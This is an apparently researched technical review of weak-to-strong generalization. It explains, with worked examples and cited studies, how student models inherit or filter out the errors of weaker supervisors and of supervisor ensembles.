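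This shows that even a small model can pick up individual habits from ordinary training data, but not that it copies anyone's mistakes, because the researchers treated the annotators' answers as correct. The annotators had also written the text, which gave the model extra clues. A student whose supervisor only labels other people's text has to work out from the items alone where that supervisor tends to go wrong. Some later researchers have wanted models to learn annotators' habits. *You Are What You Annotate* (2023), for example, tries to improve models by giving them representations of individual annotators.

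### Do larger students still copy less?

The finding that larger students copy fewer mistakes does not seem to have been directly replicated with models from 2025 or 2026. The closest earlier check is *Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024). With plain training, student-supervisor agreement fell only from 0.90 to 0.87 across its range of student sizes, and agreement was lower with the confidence loss. The direction matches the 2023 result, but agreement alone does not measure how many mistakes the students copied.

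There is reason to expect the trend to continue, because larger models generally know more, and a student can use what it knows instead of copying. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested hundreds of checkpoints (versions of a model saved during its initial training) from two families of open models. Only the later checkpoints beat their supervisors. The models' size didn't change during training, so what they had learned must have made the difference. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* also finds that larger models keep generalising better when labels contain random noise, if the training settings are right.

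But the same training may also make models better at predicting their supervisors. Newer models have seen much more model-written text than the students of 2023 had, which could make a small model's mistakes easier for them to predict. However, most of that text probably comes from capable chatbots, not from small classifiers that have just learned a task.

The concern is better founded for human supervisors. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) compares the probabilities that language models assign to wrong multiple-choice answers with how often human learners choose those answers. The match generally improved with model size, especially for Qwen models between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. Nobody had trained these models to copy the learners, so the match may simply reflect how plausible the wrong answers are. Even so, the larger models already contained more of the information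 needed to simulate human mistakes.

Recent experiments with newer students measure their gains but not how much they copy their supervisors' errors. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues used Qwen1.5-0.5B to supervise Qwen3-4B on chatbot preferences. Two of the researchers spent a week tuning four earlier methods, the best of which reached a PGR of 0.23. Teams of AI agents then searched for better methods, and their best reached 0.97.

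One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how likely the supervisor is to be wrong on each item. It uses clues such as the supervisor's confidence and whether the student's base model agrees. It then corrects the labels using these estimates and the base model's preferences, trains the student on the corrected labels, and repeats. Learning where a supervisor goes wrong can therefore help a student, if training uses that knowledge to discount the supervisor's errors rather than reproduce them. But when Wen and colleagues tried this method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was half a point, which was within the noise. They think the base model's preferences, as measured, were too weak to correct many labels.

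## When a supervisor's error passes through to the student

When each answer is a number, such as a mark or a price, theorists can calculate which part of a supervisor's error a simple student will learn. Their results explain how a more accurate supervisor can produce a worse student.

Suppose Ana and Ben mark the same handwritten exam essays, and a developer trains a student model on typed copies of the essays and their marks. Both examiners are too generous to long essays, and Ana is also too generous to neat handwriting. The student learns to reward length too, because length is visible in the typed copies. But it can't see handwriting, so if neatness has nothing to do with what an essay says, Ana's extra marks look random and average out.

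### How a student filters an error

The supervisor's answers are *g* = *f* + *e*, where *f* is the correct answers and *e* is the supervisor's error on each item. The supervisor's squared error, written |e|², is the average of *e*² over all items. We can picture *e* as an arrow of length |e|. Two errors are perpendicular if their product averages zero, as it does for length and neatness when neither predicts the other.

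A simple student can represent only some patterns, for example weighted sums of a fixed set of features. With squared loss and unlimited labels, training finds the answers closest to the supervisor's among all those the student can represent. Now split the error into two perpendicular parts, *e* = *p* + *q*. The student can represent *p*, while *q* is perpendicular to everything it can represent. If the student can also represent the correct answers, the closest it can get to *f* + *p* + *q* is *f* + *p*. By Pythagoras' theorem:

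supervisor's squared error = |p|² + |q|²

student's squared error = |p|²

The student inherits *p* in full and filters out *q*. After training, *q* is also exactly the difference between the supervisor's answers and the student's, so a developer can measure |q|² without knowing any correct answers. This quantity is called the misfit, and

**student's squared error = supervisor's squared error − misfit**

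*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) proves a more general version. The student is a pretrained model in which training adjusts only a final layer. If the student can represent two sets of answers, it must also be able to represent any blend of them (convexity). Under these conditions, the student's squared error is at most the supervisor's minus the misfit.

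The proof uses the triangle formed by the supervisor's answers, the student's answers and the correct ones. Because the set is convex, the student could move in a straight line towards the correct answers without leaving it. If the angle at the student's corner were less than 90 degrees, the first small step along that line would bring the student closer to the supervisor. But training has already found the closest point in the set, so the angle must be at least 90 degrees. The squared length of the opposite side, which is the supervisor's error, is therefore at least the sum of the squares of the other two sides.

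If the student can only approximate the correct answers or has limited data, the bound gains extra terms. The terms for limited data shrink with the fourth root of the number of labels, so halving those terms takes 16 times as many labels. In experiments on synthetic and real data, Charikar and colleagues found that students improved on their supervisors by almost exactly the misfit.

In this setting, every disagreement with the supervisor counts as improvement, but that can't be true of all students. On chess, Burns and colleagues' larger students disagreed more with their supervisors but recovered less of the gap. The identity also explains why the artificial supervisors in that study passed on nearly all their mistakes. The student could represent those supervisors' answers exactly, so the misfit was close to zero.

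### A more accurate mixture and a worse student

Let *u* be an essay's length and *v* its neatness, each measured in standard deviations above average. Ana's error is *u* + 3*v*, so she gives an essay one mark too many for each standard deviation of length and three for each standard deviation of neatness. Her squared error is 1² + 3² = 10. Ben's error is 2*u*, so his squared error is 4.

The developer can mix their marks, with weight *t* on Ana and 1 − *t* on Ben. The error of the mixture is

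t(u + 3v) + (1 − t)(2u) = (2 − t)u + 3tv

Its squared error is (2 − t)² + 9t². The student filters out neatness and inherits only (2 − t)².

| Weight on Ana | Squared error of the labels | Filtered out | Squared error of the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Ben alone) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 0.36 | 3.24 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 1 (Ana alone) | 10 | 9 | 1 |

The most accurate mixture gives Ana a weight of 0.2, but the student does best when it learns from Ana alone, even though her marks are by far the worst. Switching from Ana alone to this mixture would cut the error in the labels by 64% but more than triple the student's error, because the student would inherit 90% of the labels' error instead of 10%. Switching from Ben alone to the same mixture would improve both the labels and the student.

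If negative weights are allowed, the student can be perfect. Doubling Ana's mark and subtracting Ben's leaves an error of 6*v*, because their length biases cancel. The labels have a squared error of 36, and the student filters out all of it.

Li and Cai prove the general result for any number of supervisors. How accurate a mixture is depends on the supervisors' raw errors, including how those errors overlap. The student's accuracy depends on the same quantities after filtering. If the weights *w* add up to one and the student can represent the correct answers, then

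squared error of the labels = |w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + …|²

squared error of the student = |w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …|²

Knowing all of the supervisors' raw errors, and every correlation between them, is generally not enough to determine the student's error, which could be anywhere from zero to the full error of the labels.

Choosing the most accurate mixture can therefore be arbitrarily bad for the student. Li and Cai's proof uses one supervisor with a tiny error that the student inherits and a huge error that it filters out. Suppose the first supervisor's inherited error is 0.01 and its filtered error is 1,000, a second supervisor's are 1 and 0.01, and the two supervisors' errors are unrelated. The most accurate mixture gives the first supervisor almost no weight and leaves the student with an error of about 1. The best mixture for the student gives that supervisor almost all the weight and leaves an error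 of about 0.01.

The same reasoning shows when adding a supervisor helps. Suppose one examiner errs by *u* + *v* and a new one by *u* − *v*. Averaging their marks cancels the handwriting bias *v* and halves the error in the labels, from 2 to 1. The student's error stays at 1, because the student would have ignored handwriting anyway and both examiners share the length bias *u*. If the new examiner errs by 2*v* instead, no weighted average of the two is more accurate than the original examiner alone, yet using only the new examiner cuts the student's error from 1 to 0. The accuracy of an ensemble's labels can therefore be a poor guide to whether adding a supervisor would help the student.

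Charikar and colleagues point out that their result seems to favour supervisors with whom the student disagrees a lot. But a large disagreement, or misfit, does not guarantee an accurate student. A student that inherits an error of 100 from its supervisor and filters out 101 improves more on its supervisor than a student that inherits 0.01 and filters out 1, but it ends up far less accurate. Misfit measures how much the student gains on its supervisor, so it has the same weakness as PGR.

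All this assumes that the student can represent the correct answers. If it can't, the error it would make even with correct labels is added to whatever it inherits from its supervisor, and it beats the supervisor only if it filters out more of the supervisor's error than it adds. In one of Li and Cai's examples, training on correct labels leaves an error of 2. They compare two sets of supervisors, each with an average squared error of 5, made up of a component of 4 and a component of 1. If the student filters out the larger component, its error is 3 (2 + 1). If it inherits the larger component and filters out the smaller one, its error is 6 (2 + 4), which is worse than the supervisors' error.

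Nobody knows how often accuracy misleads developers in practice. In a simulated ensemble, Li and Cai found a rank correlation of 0.70 between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student when errors pointed equally in all directions. When the errors had more structure, the correlation fell to 0.34. All their experiments are synthetic, and they leave tests with real supervisors to future work.

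### Why some correct labels are necessary

Charikar and colleagues suggest choosing the supervisor with the smallest difference between its error and the misfit. By this rule the developer would choose Ana, since 10 − 9 is less than 4 − 0. The developer can measure the misfits, 9 and 0, from unlabelled essays, but needs some correct marks to measure the examiners' errors, 10 and 4.

Li and Cai show that no amount of unlabelled data can replace those correct marks. Their example can be adapted to essays. Suppose one examiner gives long essays higher marks, another gives them lower marks by the same amount, and long essays could really be either slightly better or slightly worse. The essays, both examiners' marks, and every student that a developer could train on them are the same in either case. Yet the student trained on the first examiner has a squared error of 3.25 if long essays are better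 and 7.25 if they are worse, and these figures are reversed for the student trained on the second examiner.

The best mixture also changes, from weights of 5/8 and 3/8 to 3/8 and 5/8. Without correct labels, the safest choice is an even split, which gives the student an extra loss of 0.25 in either world. No other method can guarantee a smaller expected loss. Because the misfit is the same in both worlds, the developer can still tell how much more accurate each student is than its own supervisor, but not which student is better.

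Even a developer who knows each supervisor's accuracy can't always predict which one will train the better student. In another example, the developer knows exactly how two supervisors learned the task and that both have a squared error of 5. The student can't fully represent the correct answers. When trained on the first supervisor, it has an error of 4.83 in one world, slightly better than the supervisor, and 7.5 in the other, much worse. When it is trained on the second supervisor, the results are reversed, with an error of 7.5 in the first world and 4.83 in the second.

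But the number of correct labels needed can be small. To choose the best weights for *m* supervisors, a developer has to estimate at most *m* − 1 quantities, however many features the student has. Li and Cai prove that with *n* randomly chosen correct labels, the student's expected extra error from imperfect weights is at most

V × (m − 1)/n

where V is an upper limit on the average squared value of the correct labels. With five supervisors, V = 1 and 400 correct labels, the expected loss is at most 0.01. This is far cheaper than training the student on correct labels alone if the task is complicated and some mixture of the supervisors is nearly right. The main danger is rare items. A random sample may contain none of the essays on which the examiners differ most, and then the developer can't tell whom to trust on them.

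### Mistakes surrounded by correct labels

In the cases so far, the student has ignored only errors it cannot represent. A classifier may also fail to learn a mistake it can represent, because learning it would mean getting similar items wrong. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) formalizes this idea as a condition called expansion.

Similar items can be treated as neighbours. For text, these could be paraphrases of one another. A robust student gives neighbours the same answer. If a mislabelled review has many correctly labelled paraphrases, a robust student can't repeat the mistake without contradicting their labels. If the supervisor got all the paraphrases wrong too, nothing stops the student from copying the mistake.

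Expansion measures how thoroughly the correct and incorrect labels are mixed together. Take any sufficiently large group of correctly labelled items, say half of them. With an expansion of 0.8, the group's neighbours must include more than 0.8 × 50% = 40% of the mislabelled items. If *α* is the supervisor's error rate within a class, *d* is the rate at which the student disagrees with the labels, and *c* is the expansion, then for a fully robust student that fits the labels reasonably well,

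student's error rate ≤ d + α(1 − 1.5c)

Suppose the supervisor is wrong on 20% of items and the student disagrees with 20% of the supervisor's labels. Without expansion, the student could be wrong on up to 40% of items, because every disagreement might be a new mistake. With an expansion of 0.8, the student is wrong on at most 16%, so it must have corrected some of the supervisor's mistakes. Real students are robust only on average, and Lang and colleagues prove a similar bound for them under a stricter form of expansion.

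Lang and colleagues tested this on film reviews. The supervisor was a crude rule that labeled a review positive if it used "incredible" more often than "horrible", and negative if the reverse. A student that only counts words can copy this rule perfectly by putting all its weight on those two words. Lang and colleagues' student was instead a simple classifier trained on features from SentenceBERT, a model that gives sentences with similar meanings similar representations.

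| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Measured expansion | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Supervisor's error rate | 11% | 33% |
| Student's disagreement with the labels | 12% | 29% |
| Student's error rate | 4% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the rule's mistakes on negative reviews, where expansion was high, but did slightly worse than the rule on positive ones. The two-answer formula gives a copying rate of about 14% on negative reviews and 59% on positive ones. These rates are approximate because the student's figures are the worst of five training runs and may come from different runs. Expansion is also hard to measure, so the researchers used an approximate search that may have missed the worst groups. Still, the student copied the same supervisor's mistakes at very different rates within one task.

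An assistant that corrects a supervisor's isolated mistakes, where similar examples are labelled correctly, removes errors that a robust student would probably have corrected anyway. If the supervisor still misreads every sarcastic review, the student has few correctly labelled sarcastic reviews to learn from, and it copies a larger share of the supervisor's remaining errors. This suggests that developers should look at where a strengthened supervisor still makes mistakes.

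### When more data does not help

A supervisor may also have a systematic bias that more labelling won't average out. *Residual-as-Teacher* (Yamamoto and Wainwright, 2026) studies supervisors that learn from correctly labelled data but smooth it too heavily, flattening real peaks and dips. Yamamoto and Wainwright consider kernel methods, which predict each answer from the answers to similar items. If the student simply matches such a supervisor's predictions, its error can stay above a fixed level however much data there is and however the student is tuned. They note that common remedies, such as adding noise or combining several supervisors, still train the student to match its supervisors' predictions.

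Their alternative is to have the supervisor predict the student's errors. The student first answers the correctly labelled items. The supervisor learns to predict how far those answers are from the correct ones, and estimates the student's errors on new items as well. The student uses these estimates to adjust its answers, and the process repeats.

If a supervisor always reports half of any pattern it finds and the correct value is 10, a student that matches the supervisor learns 5 and stays there. With the alternative method, a student that starts at 0 is too low by 10. The supervisor reports an error of 5, so the student moves to 5. The student is now too low by 5, so the supervisor reports 2.5 and the student moves to 7.5. The next step takes it to 8.75, and later steps bring it closer to 10. The supervisor is as biased as before, but its bias now applies to an error that keeps shrinking.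 In the kernel setting, Yamamoto and Wainwright prove that their method learns as fast as any method can guarantee. It also did better than matching in experiments on synthetic data and on image classification where the new images differed from the labelled ones.

The method needs correct labels, though they can come from a different mix of items than the student will face. The supervisor must also be able to detect at least part of the remaining error. If the supervisor missed a pattern entirely instead of reporting half of it, the student would never correct it. *Iterative Calibration and Learning* (2026) addresses a related problem in language models, where a developer wants to reduce a supervisor's bias without feedback on the new task.

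Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, found a similar limit in ridge regression, a linear method with a penalty on large coefficients. A supervisor whose penalty is too small fits noise in its training data, and a student with its own penalty can remove some of that noise. But the student cannot beat a supervisor whose penalty is optimal or too large. An overly large penalty suppresses real patterns along with the noise, and the student's penalty suppresses those patterns further.

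Here, improving the supervisor can eliminate the student's advantage. Once a developer has chosen the best penalty for the supervisor, the student can do no better than copy it, unless the student's own penalty is better suited to the task and so adds information the supervisor lacks. Even a student that only copies may be more accurate than before, because its supervisor has improved.

### Fine-tuned networks, classifiers and very flexible students

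Most of these results describe students with fixed features and a linear final layer. Fine-tuning usually changes the features too, and Moniri and Hassani note that Burns and colleagues saw larger gains when the features changed. Li and Cai can extend their formulas to fine-tuned networks only if training keeps the network close to its linear approximation. The formulas also fail if a developer retunes the training settings for every mixture of supervisors.

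Moniri and Hassani analysed a simple case in which the features do change: a two-layer network whose first layer is trained for a single step. The supervisor can teach the student the easy part of the task, which is specific to that task. The student has already learned the hard part in pretraining and retains it while learning from the supervisor. It therefore ends up having learned something its supervisor never did, which an account of errors passing through a fixed filter leaves out.

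Classification raises other difficulties. Classifiers usually turn their scores into probabilities, and the sets of answers they can represent are then no longer convex, so the triangle argument fails. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, prove a version that works without convexity and covers cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers:

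student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit + remainder

These are averages over the randomness in training both models. The remainder is zero if the student's predictions match the average prediction of all the supervisors that could have produced that student. Xu and colleagues suggest that an ensemble could approximate this average, which normally can't be computed. This gives ensembles some theoretical support, but the inequality guarantees an improvement only when the remainder is smaller than the misfit.

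A smaller error in the probabilities doesn't always mean fewer copied mistakes. Suppose a student should give the correct answer a probability of 90%. If it inherits an error of 30 points, it gives 60% and still answers correctly. If it inherits an error of 50 points, it gives 40% and answers wrongly. A better supervisor could reduce the inherited error on thousands of items without changing any answers, or change many answers through small shifts that move probabilities across 50%.

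In theory, a student that can represent everything inherits all of its supervisor's error if it has unlimited labels. If the developer gives the essay-marking student scans of the original pages, it can also learn Ana's handwriting bias. It then inherits her full squared error of 10, whereas the student with typed copies inherited only 1. The most accurate mixture of Ana and Ben is now also the best one for the student, with an error of 3.6. Judging supervisors by accuracy alone is therefore safer when the student can represent more, but such a student also filters out less of their error.

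Such a student may still avoid copying errors that it learns slowly. Moniri and Hassani cite work by Medvedev and colleagues, who found that in simple networks, a student much larger than its supervisor outperforms it only if training stops early. A student with scans might learn to reward length within a few hundred essays but need many thousands to learn the preference for neat handwriting. If training stops in between, the student ignores most of Ana's bias, much as if it had read only typed copies. With more essays or longer training, it learns the handwriting bias too.

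## Whether ensembles remove the mistakes that students copy

Developers who combine supervisors usually hope that when one makes a mistake, the others will outvote it. How well this works depends on how often the supervisors make the same mistakes, and on whether a student would have copied the mistakes that the vote removes.

### How much averaging removes

Suppose *m* supervisors give numerical answers. Each supervisor's errors average zero and have variance V, and the errors of any two supervisors have correlation *r*. The error of their average is (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₘ)/m. Squaring the sum in brackets gives *m* squares, which average V, and m(m − 1) products of two different errors, which average rV. Dividing by m² gives

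**error variance of the average = V(r + (1 − r)/m)**

If the errors are uncorrelated, ten supervisors cut the variance to a tenth. If the correlation *r* is 0.5, ten supervisors leave 0.5 + 0.05 = 55% of it. Adding more supervisors shrinks only the second term, so even a thousand leave just over 50%.

A student learns only part of its supervisors' error, and that part can be much more or less correlated across supervisors than their total error. Suppose each supervisor's error has a variance of 1, of which 0.8 is independent noise that the student would not learn and 0.2 is a bias towards long answers that all the supervisors share. The correlation between supervisors' errors is then 0.2, and averaging ten supervisors cuts the variance of the label error from 1 to 0.28. The variance of the student's error stays at 0.2, because averaging removes only noise that the student would not have learned.

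Shared errors limit votes too. Voting cut the error rate of the five annotators in the earlier example from 20% to 5.8% because their mistakes were independent. Now suppose that all five are wrong on the same 10% of items and that only their other mistakes are independent. The vote is then wrong on 11% of items, and about nine in ten of its mistakes are shared errors. What this does to copying depends on which kind of mistake the student prefers to copy:

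| Share of all items, unless noted | One annotator | Vote of five |
|---|---|---|
| Shared errors | 10% | 10% |
| Other errors | 10% | 1% |
| Copied errors, if the student copies 80% of shared errors and 40% of others | 12% | 8.4% |
| Copying rate in that case, as a share of the supervisor's mistakes | 60% | 76% |
| Copied errors, if the student copies 20% of shared errors and 60% of others | 8% | 2.6% |
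| Copying rate in that case, as a share of the supervisor's mistakes | 40% | 24% |

The vote removes 45% of the supervisor's mistakes in both cases. It removes two thirds of the copied errors if the student mostly copies individual habits, but less than a third if the student mostly copies shared errors.

### How often models make the same mistakes

In this example, the correlation between any two annotators' mistakes is 0.44. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that the average correlation between two real language models' mistakes was close to that, at 0.39. Kohli gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted their most common answer as correct.

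Kohli converts this into an effective number of independent votes:

m / (1 + (m − 1)r)

The effective number of independent votes is V, the error variance of a single model, divided by the error variance of the average. Nine models with an error correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. The first five already provide 1.96 of these, and adding more models with the same correlation could not raise the total above about 2.6.

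The vote was right on 72.0% of pairs, and the best single model on 71.8%. Kohli estimates that the vote would have been right on about 94% if the models had erred independently. On two similar datasets, the vote did worse than the best model, by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Among more sophisticated ways of combining the answers, the best stable method closed only 11% of the gap to independent voting, even though some of the stable methods used correct labels to set the weights. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering raised the correlation to 0.46.

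Keeping only the labels on which all nine models agree would reduce the share of wrong labels from 28% to 9%, but all nine models would share every remaining mistake. These mistakes may also be easy to learn. When all nine models were wrong, about half of their mistakes came from answering "contradiction" too readily, although that was the correct answer for only about a sixth of the pairs. A student could learn this bias from the labels, much as it learns a bias towards long answers.

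Human supervisors' errors may overlap less. Kohli estimates that ten human labels are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.08 to 0.16. But the majority label from the same annotators defined the correct answer, so a misconception that most of them share would count as correct. The estimate therefore excludes the errors that are hardest to remove by voting.

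Combining models from different companies does not remove the mistakes they share. Kohli's three most correlated pairs all combined models from different families. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same tendency in a much larger sample, by counting how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company matched more often, but so did pairs of accurate models with different developers and architectures.

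Models that choose the same wrong answer can outvote a correct minority that would have won if the wrong votes were scattered. If four of ten models are right, the correct answer wins when the other six all choose different wrong answers, but loses when five of them choose the same one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

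Goel and colleagues also found that mistakes become more alike as models improve. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Their measure of similarity corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone, yet still rose with accuracy. Harder questions explained little of the trend. A developer who replaces every member of an ensemble with a better model may therefore get more accurate labels but less benefit from combining them.

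### Overlap with the student

The student is usually a language model too, so it may share the mistakes that remain after a vote. If most models repeat a popular myth, an ensemble will label it as true, and the student may repeat it without having copied anything. The copying rate would then rise because the vote had removed the mistakes that the student didn't share. Researchers can distinguish this from closer imitation only with the correct-label control, and only if training on correct labels doesn't stop the student from repeating the myth.

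Goel and colleagues measured how much the supervisor's mistakes overlapped with the student's before training. Students gained much less from supervisors whose mistakes resembled their own, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. Much of this correlation reflects differences in accuracy, since a supervisor that is far better than the untrained student has more to teach and also resembles it less. After controlling for the accuracy gap, the correlation was −0.35, so similarity explained about 12% of the remaining variation. The researchers caution that they haven't shown that similarity causes the smaller gains, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without also changing what it can do.

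Different supervisors can also teach the student something new. Goel and colleagues' student models were right 42.2% of the time where the supervisor was right and the correct-label control was wrong. The control averaged 86.3% accuracy, and a model that was right wherever either the control or the supervisor was right would have averaged 89.2%. A good ensemble could therefore raise the student's accuracy both by removing mistakes and by adding knowledge, and accuracy alone can't show how much each contributed.

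### Bagging and boosting

Researchers have trained students on several kinds of ensemble. They mainly report accuracy or PGR rather than copied errors, so their results give only indirect evidence about copying.

*Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (Sang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tests three kinds of ensemble, using models from the GPT-2 family to judge answers to science questions as right or wrong. The first is bagging, in which each supervisor learns from a different random sample of the same training data and the supervisors then vote or average their probabilities. The second combines classifiers that read different layers of one model. The third is boosting, in which each new supervisor focuses on the items that earlier ones got wrong.

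| Supervisor | Supervisor accuracy | GPT2-medium student | GPT2-large student | GPT2-XL student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bagging experiment** | | | | |
| One GPT2-small | 66.1% | 65.9% | 67.6% | 68.2% |
| 17 GPT2-small models, bagged | 68.9% | 67.8% | 68.8% | 68.2% |
| One GPT2-medium | 69.4% | – | 71.7% | 73.0% |
| 7 GPT2-medium models, bagged | 71.4% | – | 72.7% | 73.8% |
| 13 layers of GPT2-medium | 71.9% | – | 72.1% | 73.1% |
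| **Boosting experiment** | | | | |
| One GPT2-small | 68.5% | 67.2% | 68.0% | 68.5% |
| AdaBoost | 68.6% | 67.1% | 67.5% | 67.6% |
| Gradient boosting | 69.5% | 67.2% | 68.8% | 67.9% |

Bagging 17 small models made the labels 2.8 points more accurate. The GPT2-medium student gained 1.9 points and the GPT2-large student 1.2, but the GPT2-XL student gained nothing and ended up slightly less accurate than its supervisor. Bagging GPT2-medium supervisors improved the labels by 2 points and the students by about 1. If 17 models with the original supervisor's accuracy had made mistakes independently, their vote would have been right more than 90% of the time, so these models must have shared most of their mistakes.

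That is to be expected when supervisors have the same architecture and learn from overlapping samples of the same data. They differ mainly because of chance in the sampling, which adds random mistakes rather than systematic ones. Bagging removes this noise, but a student that learns from thousands of labels can also remove it, as in the averaging example. Sang and colleagues instead attribute the largest student's lack of progress to too wide a gap between it and its supervisors. Agreement figures could help decide between these explanations. If the largest student never copied the mistakes that bagging removed, its copied errors should have stayed the same. If it did copy them, its copied errors should have fallen while its own mistakes increased.

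Combining layers produced the most accurate labels, but students learned slightly less from them than from the bagged GPT2-medium models. Sang and colleagues suggest that bagging preserved more diversity among the supervisors. The most accurate mixture may really be worse for the student, but the students differed by only 0.6 and 0.7 points, and with a test set of 2,000 items, each accuracy has a standard error of about one point. The single GPT2-small supervisor also scored 2.4 points higher in the boosting experiment than in the bagging one, a difference almost as large as the gain from bagging.

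Boosting helped the supervisors slightly and the students little or not at all. The GPT2-XL student got worse with both methods. By the third round of AdaBoost, the new supervisor was right only 52% of the time (barely better than guessing) because it was training mostly on unusual, difficult items. Sang and colleagues conclude that boosting corrected a few hard items that were unlike the rest of the data, so the student gained little from the corrections.

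### Weighting the members

A later method, *EnsemW2S* (Agrawal, Ding and colleagues, 2026), had more success with boosting. It applies boosting to individual tokens, the words or word fragments that a language model produces one at a time. Each new supervisor trains mainly on the tokens that the previous ones got wrong. To label a question, the method combines the supervisors' probabilities for each next token, giving more weight to supervisors that made fewer errors in training. The researchers used up to five supervisors with 3 billion parameters each to train a student with 7 billion.

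| | Supervisor, single → ensemble | Student, single → ensemble | Correct-label control | Student's shortfall, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (science) | 54.0% → 57.0% | 56.7% → 58.7% | 59.4% | 2.7 → 0.7 |
| Quartz (cause and effect) | 81.3% → 85.2% | 85.0% → 88.1% | 88.8% | 3.8 → 0.7 |
| Math-mc (mathematics) | 61.7% → 64.0% | 62.9% → 65.0% | 65.9% | 3.0 → 0.9 |

The last column shows how far the student fell short of the control, which is a rough measure of the net harm from wrong labels. The ensemble removed 71% to 82% of this shortfall, the best sign so far that combining supervisors can remove mistakes that students would have copied.

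A smaller gap does not prove that the students copied fewer mistakes, because a student can also close the gap by learning something from the ensemble that the control did not learn. The students had also trained on the correctly labelled half of the data, which rewards copying less than the usual experiment does. When the supervisors had learned only from easy questions and labelled hard ones, the ensemble helped less. The shortfall fell from 4.2 to 1.8 points on Quartz, but only from 5.8 to 4.5 on ARC. One would expect the supervisors to share the most mistakes on hard questions.

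The ensemble's accuracy depended on how its supervisors were weighted. When Agrawal and colleagues weighted five supervisors equally, the ensemble was usually no more accurate than a single supervisor, and with the larger supervisors it was up to 5 points less accurate.

In further tests with an older family of models, some students improved even though their labels got worse. With supervisors of 1 billion parameters and a student of 2.8 billion, the ensemble correctly answered 53.4% of the hard Quartz questions used for training, compared with 54.3% for a single supervisor. The student's accuracy still rose from 58.1% to 59.4%. Several other pairs showed the same pattern. The differences are small, but they suggest that an ensemble can make students less likely to copy mistakes in the labels, even when it doesn't reduce the number of mistakes.

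### Letting the student see disagreement

A vote hides how divided the supervisors were. In *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2024) keep this information by training the student on every supervisor's answer. In their Bayesian version, the student predicts a distribution over the labels that different supervisors might give, rather than a single label. This distribution can be narrow where the supervisors agree and broad where they don't. They also used a confidence loss, which gives weight to the student's own answers.

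Five different models with about a billion parameters each judged answers to science questions, and a model with 7 billion parameters learned from them.

| Supervision | Student accuracy, plain training | Student accuracy, with confidence loss |
|---|---|---|
| Best single supervisor for each kind of training | 83.2% | 84.3% |
| Five supervisors, losses averaged | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| Five supervisors, Bayesian method | 83.1% | 86.6% |

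The control reached 89.8%. With plain training, five supervisors were no better than the best one. With the confidence loss, the Bayesian method cut the student's shortfall from 5.5 points to 3.2. Disagreement among supervisors may therefore be most useful when training also lets the student use its existing knowledge. If three supervisors label an answer correct and two label it incorrect, an uncertain label leaves the student more room to keep its own prediction. With only three supervisors, simple averaging did worse than the best of the three alone.

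The five supervisors were right on about 71% of items, and Cui and colleagues report that they agreed with one another on about 75%. Cui and colleagues consider that agreement low enough for the supervisors to complement each other well, but independent models with the same accuracy would agree on only 59% of items. By the two-answer formula, 75% agreement means that two supervisors were both wrong on about 16% of items, so when one was wrong, the other was also wrong more than half the time. The correlation between their errors is about 0.39, the same as among Kohli's much newer models. At that correlation, the five supervisors are worth about two independent ones.

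Their PGR figures also need careful interpretation. The Bayesian method's PGR of 83% is an average over the five individual supervisors and does not use the accuracy of their combined labels. If the combined labels were right on, say, 78% of items, PGR measured against them would be 73%. The student would be equally accurate, but more of the gain over the individual supervisors would be attributed to combining their labels.

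### Letting the student choose its supervisor

In the Colombian law test, at least one model almost always answered correctly, but the others often outvoted it. Liu and Alahi (2024), in *Co-Supervised Learning*, try to find the right supervisor for each item. They split ImageNet's 1,000 picture classes among up to eight specialists, each trained on 125 classes. The student first learns from a generalist. For each picture, the method then picks the specialist whose answer is closest to the student's current answer. It discards labels that differ too much from the student's predictions and trains the student again on the rest.

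If someone who knew the correct answers had picked the specialists, each doubling of their number would have raised label accuracy by more than 5 points. The student's choices achieved about two thirds of that improvement. With eight specialists and the filter, PGR was more than 15% higher than with a single supervisor. On DomainNet, which includes photographs, sketches, paintings and other images, six specialists raised PGR by 14% to 17%. Liu and Alahi tested only image classifiers and did not count copied errors.

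Their method could remove some copied errors and preserve others. If the student has already learned to recognise wolves, it will pick the wolf specialist and reject a label of "husky". But if it has copied the generalist's error of labelling wolves as huskies, it may pick the husky specialist, which has never learned about wolves and will agree with it, so the filter will keep the wrong label. The overall gain suggests that the student's choices helped more often than they hurt, but it doesn't show how many of the generalist's mistakes the student kept. Comparing the student's mistakes with the generalist's after each round would show that.

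### When the student searches for shared errors

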